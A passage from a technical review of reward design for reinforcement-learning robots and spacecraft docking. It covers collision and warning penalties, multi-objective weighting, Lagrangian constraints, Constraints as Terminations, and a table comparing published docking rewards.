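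All seven of these rewards include shaping, while the junction and LeTS-Drive rewards do not. The car keeps the shaping rewards it collects before the crash, like the diving spacecraft in the 2022 docking task. The way researchers choose the weights probably also contributes. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved well. Trial and error favours weights that make learning easy, such as a low collision penalty, which lets an untrained policy keep driving.

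#### How far to trust the comparison

The distances depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues ignore discounting, assume faultless driving until the crash, and use a trip of 1 km where a paper gives too little information. For LeTS-Drive, they assume that a parked car receives the step penalty for 120 seconds and that the crash happens at 1.35 m/s, the average speed of a successful trip. The result rises from 1.02 km to about 3.2 km with 60 seconds of waiting, and to about 11 km with a crash at 5 m/s, both still far below 2,000 km.

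The human figures are not fully comparable, because they count only police-recorded collisions, on all kinds of road, while several of the rewards apply to short, difficult manoeuvres. One of the nine rewards was also written for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

The calculation gives the worst driving that would earn a higher return than not driving. A trained policy may crash much less often than this, because avoiding a crash usually still raises the return. The calculation is most useful for finding mistakes of several orders of magnitude, which seem to be common.

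### What a collision penalty leaves out

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* tests whether a collision penalty makes a robot keep its distance from obstacles. In Hao's main experiments, a simulated arm must move its tip past two upright pillars to reach a goal. The policy observes the tip's position and velocity and the goal's position, but nothing about the pillars. The pillars' usual positions are the same in every episode, so the policy can learn them by trial and error, but each pillar also drifts by up to 15 mm along one axis.

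During training the pillars have a radius of 3 cm. Hao tests the finished policies with radii of up to 5.5 cm, using 50 goals for each policy. A test counts as a *safe success* if the tip reaches the goal without touching a pillar.

Some policies trained with a collision penalty and no charge for passing close. Others also received a warning penalty that begins 8 cm from a pillar's surface. At a clearance of $x$ metres, each pillar adds a penalty per step of

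$$1.5\left(\frac{0.08-x}{0.08}\right)^2$$

The penalty is 0.375 at 4 cm and 1.5 at the surface. Inside the pillar it stays at 1.5, on top of the collision penalty.

Contact therefore costs more under the reward with the warning, which could explain a difference by itself. To check this, Hao also trained policies without the warning but with the collision penalty raised from 0.2 per step to 5 and to 10:

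| Penalties in training | Closest approach, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 3 cm | Safe success, 4 cm | Safe success, 5.5 cm | Robust runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, 0.2 per step | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Collision, 5 per step | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Collision, 10 per step | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Collision, 0.2 per step, plus warning | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

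Each run used a different random seed, and a run counts as robust if it had at least 50% safe success at the largest radius. With the original pillars, the policies with and without the warning did about equally well, so a test under training conditions would not have revealed the problem. Increasing the radius by only 5 mm cut safe success without the warning to 69.3%.

The larger penalties reduced collisions under training conditions. With a penalty of 10 per step, the collision rate with the original pillars fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. But the clearance increased by only 8 mm, and most runs still failed with larger pillars.

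#### Why more penalty gives little more distance

A simplified calculation shows the limit. Suppose a pillar's surface can be up to 15 mm on either side of its usual place, with every position equally likely. An arm that passes $g$ millimetres from the usual surface hits the pillar with probability $(15-g)/30$. If the crash penalty is $C$, each extra millimetre of clearance, up to 15 mm, lowers the expected penalty by $C/30$, so a large enough $C$ makes the longer path worthwhile.

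At 15 mm the chance of contact reaches zero, and further clearance only lengthens the path, so penalties of 10 and 10,000 would both lead to a clearance of 15 mm. The policy's actions also vary at random during training, which widens the clearance somewhat, but a collision penalty can still only make a robot allow for the variation it meets in training.

The warning penalty rewards extra clearance even when there is no chance of contact. A potential-based version would not, because its total is the same for a close pass and a wide one. Hao's warning works only if it changes the best policy.

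Another remedy would be to vary pillar size during training, so that the collision penalty applies to large pillars as well. Hao deliberately left this out because he wanted to test the policy on sizes absent from training. An engineer who knows the likely range of sizes has no such reason to leave it out.

#### Checks on the result

Hao removed only the warning near the pillars and kept a penalty for passing above them. Safe success at the largest radius was 7.5%, so the benefit came from the warning. He also gave 20 policies the position and size of both pillars but no warning. They still collided in 83.1% of tests at the largest radius, compared with at most 1.2% for policies that had both the same information and the warning. He suggests, but did not test, that a penalty of 0.2 per step was too small to make a detour worthwhile.

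Two other training algorithms, SAC and TD3, gave similar results. At the largest radius, safe success with SAC was 85.1% with the warning and 2.9% without it. With TD3, it was 85.5% and 5.1%. However, under each algorithm, two of the 20 runs with the warning failed to learn to reach the goal.

The PPO policies with the warning followed paths about 19% longer (0.57 m instead of 0.48 m). They missed the goal in 5.7% of tests with the original pillars, mostly when the goal was at the far edge of the goal area. Doubling the weight of the warning almost eliminated collisions, but 3 of 10 runs then hardly ever reached the goal.

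The arm also follows the same path whatever the size of the pillars, so its average clearance falls from 47.9 mm to 22.9 mm as their radius grows by 25 mm. A conventional planner that had information about the pillars kept about 49 mm of clearance at every pillar size and never collided, but its paths were more than twice as long.

All these results come from one simulated task, in which the tip can pass through a pillar and the program ignores collisions with the rest of the arm. Hao tested only two larger penalties, with ten runs each, and does not rule out that an even larger one would work. He also did not compare the warning with formal safety constraints.

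### Penalising unsafe speed in docking

The speeding penalty in the 2022 docking study also gives the craft feedback before contact. It subtracts at least 0.1 from the reward for every step the craft spends above its speed limit, even far from the chief, so ten steps of speeding reduce the reward at least as much as a crash. The crash penalty applies only at the docking boundary, when it is often too late for the craft to brake.

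Hamilton and colleagues trained ten policies for each configuration, with different random seeds, and tested each policy 100 times. The study includes four batches with the plain reward and four with the speeding penalty, in both two and three dimensions. The table averages the four batches, using PPO and no safety filter in training or testing:

| Task and reward | Episodes that end in docking | Steps in breach of a safety limit, per episode | Episode length |
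|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, plain | 33% | 137 | 314 steps |
| 2D, speeding penalty | 76% | 1.1 | 740 steps |
| 3D, plain | 26% | 153 | 370 steps |
| 3D, speeding penalty | 84% | 1.1 | 724 steps |

Batches with the same reward should differ only by chance, yet docking rates among the plain two-dimensional batches spanned more than 25 percentage points. An average over ten seeds is therefore quite uncertain here. Even so, every batch with the penalty had a higher docking rate than every batch without it.

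The penalty probably increased docking by encouraging the policy to slow down long before the boundary. Hamilton and colleagues did not try a larger crash penalty instead, so their experiment can't show which would have worked better.

They ranked the configurations' effectiveness by how consistently each produced the best policies when tested without the filter, and broke ties by learning speed. Training with a speeding penalty and no filter came first. Training with the filter and a penalty for each intervention came second. It often did better with PPO but less well with SAC.

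Policies trained with the filter and no penalty sometimes came to depend on the filter. In one two-dimensional batch, they docked in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. The filter had corrected their unsafe commands during training, but the training had not discouraged those commands.

With SAC, the speeding penalty improved safety but not docking. In one two-dimensional comparison, it cut breaches from 375 steps per episode to 18, but the docking rate rose only from zero to 0.5%. Episodes lasted 996 of the 1,000 steps allowed, so these policies mostly stayed slow until time ran out. Hamilton and colleagues attribute SAC's difficulty partly to reward values meant for PPO. A policy can avoid a speeding penalty by never approaching, so the rest of the reward still has to favor docking.

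### Collisions that end the episode and collisions that only cost

A designer also has to decide what happens after a collision. If it ends the episode, the policy loses $C$ and also the return $V$ that it would have earned by carrying on. If the episode continues, the policy loses only the charge for the steps in contact:

$$\text{ending collision: } C+V \qquad\qquad \text{non-ending collision: } c_{\text{hit}}\times\text{steps in contact}$$

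When a collision ends the episode, its effect on the return depends on how good the policy is. A craft about to dock might have an expected remaining return of 0.9, so with a crash penalty of 1, crashing lowers its return by 1.9. A beginner in the simplified docking task from the earlier sections has an expected return of −2, so crashing raises its return by 1. If a collision doesn't end the episode, the penalty is the same for both.

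Hao let episodes continue after contact, which avoided the collapse of his preliminary runs but kept the total penalty for contact small. An arm moving at full speed spends only one or two steps inside a 6 cm pillar, so it loses 0.2 to 0.4 in reward and can still earn the success bonus of 5.

If collisions ended the episode, a capable arm that collided would lose most of that bonus. The total loss would be of the same order as the penalty of 5 per step that Hao tested. That penalty produced no extra clearance, so ending the episode probably would not have made the arm keep its distance either.

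Different collisions in one task can follow different rules. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated drones to catch another drone in nets hung beneath them. Catching it earns 10, and the pursuers pay 0.04 per step until then. The other main penalties are:

| Event | Penalty | Ends the episode |
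|---|---|---|
| Pursuer's body touches the target | 0.1 | no |
| Pursuer hits another pursuer | 10 | yes |
| Drone hits the ground or leaves the arena | 30 | yes |

A pursuer has to get very close to the target to catch it, and early attempts will often end in contact. The small penalty for this contact lets the pursuer continue and gradually learn to use the net. Pursuers gain nothing from being close to each other. In early experiments with mild penalties for collisions between pursuers, they were slower to learn tactics that spread the team out, so Gavin and Bronz switched to a large penalty and ended the episode when pursuers collided.

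The final team of three pursuers caught its strongest opponent in 88.4% of 10,000 simulated episodes, and pursuers crashed in about 8%. These results are for the whole system, and Gavin and Bronz report no comparison that isolates the collision rules. The rule for collisions between pursuers also combines a large penalty with ending the episode early, so the separate effect of the penalty is unknown.

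Under their rule, the collision penalty of 10 equals the total step penalty over 250 steps, so in a longer episode a team with no chance of catching the target could lose less by colliding early to end the episode. The trained pursuers did not do this, presumably because they had learned to catch the target.

In docking, as in the chase, success and failure happen in the same place, which is a reason to let the policy continue after a minor collision early in training. But Hamilton and colleagues argue that a crash should end the simulation because a real vehicle could not recover from it. If the simulation continues, the policy also has to learn what to do after a crash, which is a different task. A designer who relaxes the rule at first should restore it before training ends, as *SEA-Nav* does by changing the chance that a collision ends the episode.

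### When to raise the penalty and when to add a warning

Two tests of a trained policy help the designer choose the crash penalty. The first counts crashes under training conditions. If there are too many, the designer can calculate how much crash risk is worth taking under the current reward, and raise the penalty if that risk is too high. If it is already low enough, the policy needs more or better training, and a larger penalty may only make it avoid the task.

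The second test changes the conditions, for example with a larger obstacle or a weaker thruster, and measures how close the robot comes to failure. A policy that is safe in the first test but fails the second needs either a warning before contact or training that includes the new conditions. Hao's results suggest that raising the collision penalty would not reliably fix this.

The warning zone should be wider than the clearance the designer wants, because the policy settles partway into it, where the benefit of a little more clearance no longer outweighs the reward lost by taking a longer path. If the warning penalty is quadratic, like Hao's, and each extra millimetre of detour reduces the reward by a roughly constant amount, doubling the penalty's weight should halve how far the policy intrudes into the zone. Hao's measurements roughly agree. With an 80 mm zone and weights of 0.75, 1.5 and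 3, the policies intruded 55, 34 and 12 mm.

For docking, a warning is better based on the craft's speed at a given distance. Distance alone would be the wrong basis, because the craft has to get close. At 30 m from the chief, the tighter speed limit in the 2022 task is about 0.26 m/s, and a craft at that speed can stop within half a metre, well before the boundary at 20 m.

Adding a warning penalty can also require a larger crash penalty. A craft travelling 1 m/s above the speed limit needs 12 steps of full braking to get back under it and accumulates about 1.65 in speeding penalties on the way, while the penalty for a crash is 1. If the boundary is only a step or two away, a craft that hasn't yet learned to dock can lose less by crashing than by avoiding the crash and slowing down elsewhere. The crash penalty should therefore be larger than the total speeding penalty for a typical recovery.

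## Balancing safety, fuel and time: weighted sums and constraints

The weights in a reward determine how much fuel a policy should use to save time. The 2024 docking reward of Hamilton and colleagues subtracts the same amount for a second of flight as for 1 m/s of delta-v. Leaving discounting aside, a policy therefore gains by using up to 1 m/s of delta-v to arrive one second sooner. A 12 kg craft with 1-newton thrusters needs 12 seconds of full thrust along one axis to produce that much delta-v, so this reward gives fuel very little weight relative to time.

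A weighted sum applies the same prices in every state. The craft trades fuel for time at the same rate whether its tank is full or nearly empty, and whether it is 100 m from the chief or about to touch it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (2026) describes a much longer orbital transfer in the same way, as the problem of minimising

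$$\int_{t_0}^{t_f}\left(1+k\lVert u(t)\rVert^2\right)dt$$

Here $u$ is the thrust command, and the single number $k$ sets the price of thrust against time for the whole flight.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a designer scores three policies from 0 to 1 on safety and on fuel saving. A cautious policy scores (1, 0), a frugal one scores (0, 1), and a moderate one scores (0.45, 0.45). With a weight of $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on fuel saving, the totals are:

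| Policy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Cautious | $w$ |
| Moderate | $0.45$ |
| Frugal | $1-w$ |

The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the moderate policy is never the best. As $w$ passes 0.5, the best policy jumps from frugal to cautious, and trying finer weights will not produce a compromise. If the moderate policy scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would be the best for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

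One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of scores of the policies that no other policy dominates. All three policies in the example are on the front, but the moderate one lies in a dent, so no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum.

If only the long-run average matters, an operator can ignore the moderate policy, which scores 0.45 on both objectives. Tossing a coin before each mission to choose between the cautious and frugal policies would average 0.5 on both. But every individual mission would then be either unsafe or wasteful, so this is a poor approach for an operator with only one spacecraft.

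### Learning many trade-offs at once

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps the objectives as separate numbers during training and learns behaviour for many weightings. Some methods train a collection of policies that together approximate the Pareto front. Others train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, as *PCHC* (2026) does for a humanoid robot. Either way, the designer can look at the available trade-offs before choosing a weighting.

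Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to approximating a Pareto front. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) approximate one within minutes on graphics processors and train a simulated humanoid to walk under six objectives.

The best evidence for a real robot comes from Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*. They trained one policy for a four-legged Unitree Go2 with three adjustable weights, for following commands, keeping the body stable and saving energy. Each simulated training run used a random set of weights, so the policy learned to respond to them. They then tested 100 sets of weights in simulation. For 67 of them, no other set did at least as well on all three objectives and better on at least one. Raising a weight usually improved the matching objective.

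On the real robot they changed only the weights. These are the averages of five trials on a fast route:

| Emphasis | Energy per metre | Position error | Peak attitude deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 180.5 J | 1.59 m | 0.266 rad |
| Energy | 125.7 J | 1.64 m | 0.168 rad |
| Stability | 208.7 J | 0.92 m | 0.109 rad |
| Following commands | 289.3 J | 1.19 m | 0.213 rad |

Emphasising energy cut energy use by 30%, and emphasising stability cut attitude deviation by 59%. Emphasising stability also gave the lowest position error, lower even than emphasising commands. Because the objectives affect one another, an operator has to test what each setting does.

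*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes training satellite inspection policies over a range of reward weightings so that an operator could change priorities during a mission. These policies used much less fuel than the baseline policies and still inspected well.

Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that their method combines the objectives linearly and so misses any solutions on non-convex parts of the Pareto front. They also fixed some terms, such as those for foot contact and posture, so that the operator could not adjust them. The robot then fell in 6% of difficult tests, compared with up to 21.8% when these terms were handled in other ways, which suggests that some requirements are better left out of the trade-off.

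### Finding weights by experiment

Most designers want one policy, so they have to find one set of weights. Even a single weight can be hard to set, as van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection Using Illumination*. Their simulated deputy spacecraft flies around a chief spacecraft and inspects sunlit points on its surface. It earns 0.1 for each new point and loses $w$ for each metre per second of delta-v. When $w$ was small, the policy did almost nothing to save fuel. A large $w$ taught it to end the episode as soon as possible, which is the early-termination preference described earlier.

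The solution was to adjust the delta-v weight $w$ according to the policy's performance. Training starts at $w=0.001$, where the reward for inspecting one new point offsets the penalty for 100 m/s of delta-v. Whenever the policy inspects more than 90% of the points on average for 1,500 steps, $w$ rises by 0.00005. If the average drops below 80%, $w$ falls by the same amount, but never below its starting value. The maximum is 0.1, where one new point offsets 1 m/s. Reaching the maximum takes at least 1,980 increases, or about 3 million of the 10 million training steps.

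Fuel use climbed early in training and then declined, while coverage stayed high. Across ten policies, averaging the middle half of the results, final coverage was 99.8% with 18.1 m/s of delta-v under a simple lighting model, and 98.8% with 16.3 m/s under a more detailed one. Van Wijk and colleagues report no run with a fixed weight for comparison, so the case for the schedule rests on their account of the tuning. If $w$ reaches its maximum, the policy is again maximising an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight that somebody had to choose.

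*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the share of successful penalty weights shrank as the number of requirements grew. Its grid searches covered penalties for unwanted behaviour, such as entering lava or having no energy. Weights that were too low had no effect, and weights that were too high distracted the agent from its main task. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in the largest search, none of the 343 combinations of weights produced a policy that solved the task and met all three requirements. A finer grid might have found one, but each combination required a separate training run.

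#### What people do when they tune a reward

Engineers rarely search so systematically. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design a reward for a very small problem. All 30 had research or course experience in reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students.

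The task took place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with the learning algorithm and its settings.

The rewards submitted by 53% of the participants had the wrong best policy in at least one layout of the grid. The usual cause was that people rated each state by how good it seemed in itself, as 83% of them did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, which collects 0.3 on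 nearly every step, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. A craft that hovers near its target to collect a small reward exploits the same mistake.

Tuning also fits a reward to the settings of the training run. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple learner performed with each, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. An engineer who tunes the weights and later changes the discount factor may therefore have to tune them again.

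The participants' own choices showed a similar problem, though the evidence is weaker. Booth and colleagues examined 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. To count as better, a reward needed only four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The study also used one toy problem, and in a real docking task the designer seldom has such a clear score to check the reward against.

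### Replacing a price with a limit

Many requirements are easier to state as limits than as weights. *Agile Tradespace Exploration for Space Rendezvous Mission Design via Transformers* (2025) describes a common method in spacecraft trajectory design that keeps one objective and turns the others into upper bounds. This method can find policies in the non-convex parts of the trade-off curve, which weighted sums miss. In the example with three policies, a designer who asks for the most fuel saving with a safety score of at least 0.4 gets the moderate policy.

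*Constrained reinforcement learning* applies the idea to learned policies. The standard problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is the expected total of some cost, and $b$ is the limit. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then without discounting $J_C$ is the probability of crashing, and $b=0.01$ allows one crash in 100 episodes. The designer chooses a crash rate and no longer has to work out how large a crash penalty would produce it.

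The usual way to solve this problem is to rewrite it as a *Lagrangian*:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl[J_C(\pi)-b\bigr]$$

The number $\lambda$ is called the *multiplier*. For any fixed value of $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises $J_R-\lambda J_C$. That is a weighted sum, and in the crash example $\lambda$ is simply the crash penalty $C$. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training:

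$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,[J_C(\pi)-b]\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The penalty rises while the policy crashes too often and falls when it crashes less than the limit allows. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. Van Wijk and colleagues' schedule is a rough hand-made relative of this rule, with coverage as the requirement and the fuel price as the number that moves.

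With a tight limit, the rule can raise $\lambda$ much faster than it lowers it. Suppose the limit is a 1% crash rate, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the success bonus is 1. While half of all episodes end in a crash, $\lambda$ rises by 0.049 per update, reaching 9.8 after 200 updates. At that penalty, trying to dock is better than staying away only if more than about 91% of attempts succeed. If the policy responds by staying away, it stops crashing, but $\lambda$ then falls by only 0.001 per update and takes 9,800 updates to return to zero. An automatic penalty can therefore discourage docking as much as a badly chosen fixed one, unless the designer caps it or introduces the limit gradually.

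#### Why multipliers oscillate

The three policies also show how the multiplier can fail to settle. Suppose again that the designer wants the most fuel saving with a safety score of at least 0.4. Ignoring terms that are the same for every policy, the Lagrangian is $\lambda$ for the cautious policy, 1 for the frugal policy and $0.45+0.45\lambda$ for the moderate one. The frugal policy has the highest value when $\lambda$ is below 1, but it violates the safety limit, so $\lambda$ rises past 1. The cautious policy then has the highest value, and because it is safer than required, $\lambda$ falls again. Training swings between these two and never selects the moderate policy, even though only the moderate policy both meets the limit and saves fuel.

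Real policies change more gradually, but similar swings occur because a policy needs many updates to respond to a new penalty, and by then the penalty has moved too far. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers widely recognise this instability even in methods with one multiplier. The paper is about a network that gives each state its own multiplier, which makes the oscillation worse.

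Several remedies use methods from control engineering. The basic rule responds only to the accumulated excess over the limit. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) rule also responds to the current excess and to how fast it is changing, which damps the swings. But in experiments with several limits at once, *LOCU* (2026) found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow range of PID settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation with a more elaborate controller, but only in simulation.

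Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the optimisation problem instead. The Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so for a fixed policy the exact solution for $\lambda$ is always either zero or the largest allowed value. Their version avoids jumps between the two, and it kept average cost within its limits in all six settings they tested.

#### A good average can hide a disaster

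Even a perfectly stable multiplier controls only an average. A policy that exceeds a force limit by 1 newton in every episode has the same average excess as one that stays within the limit in 999 episodes and exceeds it by 1,000 newtons in one. A limit on total cost also doesn't restrict when the cost occurs. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid such limits for this reason when capturing space debris. A policy could hit the debris too hard at first contact and still meet the limit by being gentle afterwards, but that one impact might break the debris or knock it away.

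### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, act on each violation as it happens. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, reduces the reward for the current step and all later steps whenever the robot breaks a limit. The policy maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t}\left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right)r_t$$

where $\delta$ is 0 if the robot is within all its limits and otherwise depends on the size of the violation:

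$$\delta=\max_i\;p_i\,\min\left(1,\;\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Here $c_i^{+}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and $p_i$ is the largest reduction the limit can cause. If $p_i$ is 0.25 and the violation is half of $c_i^{\max}$, $\delta$ is 0.125 and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from then on. This is mathematically the same as ending the episode with a probability of 12.5%, but the simulation carries on, so the robot can practise recovering.

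#### Why future rewards must be positive

Let $F$ be the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of everything after it. A violation changes $F$ to $(1-\delta)F$. The difference, $\delta F$, is a loss only if $F$ is positive.

A walking robot that receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 has an $F$ of 100, so a violation with $\delta=0.125$ lowers its return by 12.5. In the simplified docking task from earlier sections, a hovering craft that receives a reward of −0.02 per step has an $F$ of −2, so speeding with the same $\delta$ raises its return by 0.25. Speeding also raises the return of a craft that is bound to crash, because it reduces the crash penalty still to come.

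Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that no reward is negative. They note that this loses no generality if rewards have a lower bound, because a designer can add a constant to every step's reward until none is below zero. This is harmless in a task that never ends, which is the case their equations describe. In docking, however, the constant acts as an alive bonus, and adding 0.05 per step to the simplified task would again make hovering better than docking for a bonus of 1. Adding exactly 0.02 avoids this problem, but $F$ is then zero until the policy has learned to dock, so breaking a limit has no effect on the return before that point.

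The method therefore suits tasks with a steady positive reward. To make docking fit, designers could let the episode continue after contact and reward the craft for staying safely attached.

#### Results on a walking robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits on torque, joint speed, contact force and style of movement. In simulation on flat ground, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for another constrained method, and earned more reward. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robot learned nothing. They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never receives a useful signal. They set $p_i$ to 1 only for dangerous events such as knee collisions, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other limits.

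On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 79% of attempts over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's base, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Safety and task success still competed in another version that treated following the commanded speed as a limit too. It succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the gain in success came on stairs that the robot had to climb sideways, which the first version often did not attempt.

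### Capturing a tumbling satellite

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues adapted this method for the two-armed spacecraft described earlier, which captures a tumbling object in simulation. Their reward fits the method well because every term is positive and an episode continues for its full 30 seconds after a successful capture, so capturing the object early never forfeits reward.

They also avoid the fixed prices of an ordinary weighted sum. A number $g$, which they call the proximity gate, depends on the distance $d$ to the object in metres:

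$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d-0.55)/0.03}}$$

At 0.65 m, $g$ is about 0.03, and at 0.45 m it is about 0.97. The reward for holding the arms still is weighted by $5(1-g)$, and the reward for tracking the object's faces with the arms is weighted by $10g$. As the spacecraft approaches, the first weight therefore falls and the second rises. A sum with fixed weights would reward both behaviours at every distance, although they conflict.

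The gate also multiplies the commands to the arms, so the arms barely move while the spacecraft is far from the debris. Otherwise, the policy could reach out and pull the debris closer instead of flying to it. The spacecraft has a mass of 150 kg and the debris can be as light as 15 kg, so pulling would be the easier way to earn the reward for closing the distance, but it would make the debris move out of control.

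The third part is the pair of speed limits described earlier, a loose one for the approach and a tight one during contact, each with its own $c_i^{\max}$. To test it, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained a version with one limit that switches from loose to tight at contact. That version has the right limit in each phase, but both phases share one scale. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated trials for each version:

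| Gate on reward | Gate on arm commands | Scales for the speed limits | Success | Delta-v used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | separate | 99.5% | 0.045 m/s |
| yes | no | separate | 97.3% | 0.189 m/s |
| no | yes | separate | 92.1% | 0.727 m/s |
| no | no | separate | 54.6% | 0.707 m/s |
| yes | yes | shared | 23.8% | 0.254 m/s |
| no | no | shared | 36.9% | 0.733 m/s |

Either gate is enough for a high success rate when the limits have separate scales. The reward gate also greatly reduces fuel use, since every version without it used about 16 times as much delta-v as the full design. Making the limits share one scale was the most harmful change. With a shared scale and both gates, the robot gripped the object in every trial and rarely lost it, but usually left too much residual motion. This supports the team's explanation that large violations during the approach make small ones during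 contact negligible by comparison.

The last two rows are harder to explain, because with a shared scale the gates lowered the success rate. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds for these versions, so the gap between 99.5% and 97.3% could be luck. The drops to 54.6% and 23.8% are less likely to be luck because they are much larger.

In the full design's 1,000 trials, the object never hit the body of the spacecraft. Contact force exceeded the 20-newton limit in 0.27% of steps, or about 4 of the 1,500 steps in an episode. Those steps came mostly at first contact, the moment that had led the team to reject limits on total cost. Reacting to every violation makes such force peaks rare but does not rule them out, and the team says the method offers no worst-case guarantee.

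### Choosing the limits

A designer who replaces weights with limits still has to choose numbers. Some come from the hardware, such as the 3 newton-metres of torque that Solo-12's motors should not exceed. Others are matters of judgement. Chane-Sane and colleagues limit the robot's tilt to 0.1 radians, but only on flat ground. When they applied this and the other style limits everywhere, success on the obstacles fell from 79% to 34%, because a robot has to tilt its body to climb. With a Lagrangian method, a limit that no policy can meet would make the multiplier keep rising, and the penalty would eventually outweigh the rest of the reward.

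Limits do have the advantage of physical units. An engineer can take a maximum contact force from a structural analysis, but no analysis gives how many reward points a newton is worth. No analysis gives $p_i$ either, so in Constraints as Terminations the designer still has to find one number for each limit by experiment.

Like a crash penalty, a limit doesn't reward extra safety margin, so the designer has to set the limit stricter than the task requires. For example, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained with a limit of 0.02 radians per second on the captured object's rotation, while their success test allows 0.03.

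## Published docking and rendezvous rewards compared

Four recent studies publish enough of their rewards to check against the formulas in the earlier sections. Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained controllers to dock from 100 to 150 m away. *From Orbit Matching to Docking* (October 2026) covers a whole rendezvous with five controllers that take over from one another. *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (Holt, Origer and Izzo, 2025) covers networks trained for interplanetary flights and for landings on an asteroid and a comet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (November 2026) covers satellites with weak electric thrusters, which take many orbits to meet. The table also includes the docking controller from *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft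 Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning*, which uses two discount factors.

| Task | Terminal rewards | Penalties at each step | Shaping | Discount factor | Time limit | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024 | +1 docking, −1 crash | 0.01, plus 0.01 per m/s of delta-v and of speeding | change in a function of distance, about 1 in total | not stated | 2,000 steps | 0% to 100%, depending on thrust settings |
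| Close approach from 80–120 m, *From Orbit Matching to Docking* | +100 success, −100 failure | distance in metres ÷ 10, speed, delta-v, approach angle | none | 0.99 | 900 steps | 100% |
| Docking from 8–12 m, same study | +100 success, −500 failure | same terms | none | 0.99 | 900 steps | 100% |
| Transfers and landings, Holt and colleagues | penalty for the remaining error | time or fuel, spread over the flight | none | none | varies | 74.5% to 100% with disturbances |
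| Low-thrust rendezvous, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* | none | orbital error, thrust squared | 10 × reduction in error | 0.995 | 10,000 steps in tests | 88.4% to 100%, depending on tolerance |
| Docking from 20 m, *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* | +1,000 docking | tracking error, control effort, collision | none | 0.98 and 0.995 | 150 steps in training, 250 in tests | 100% |

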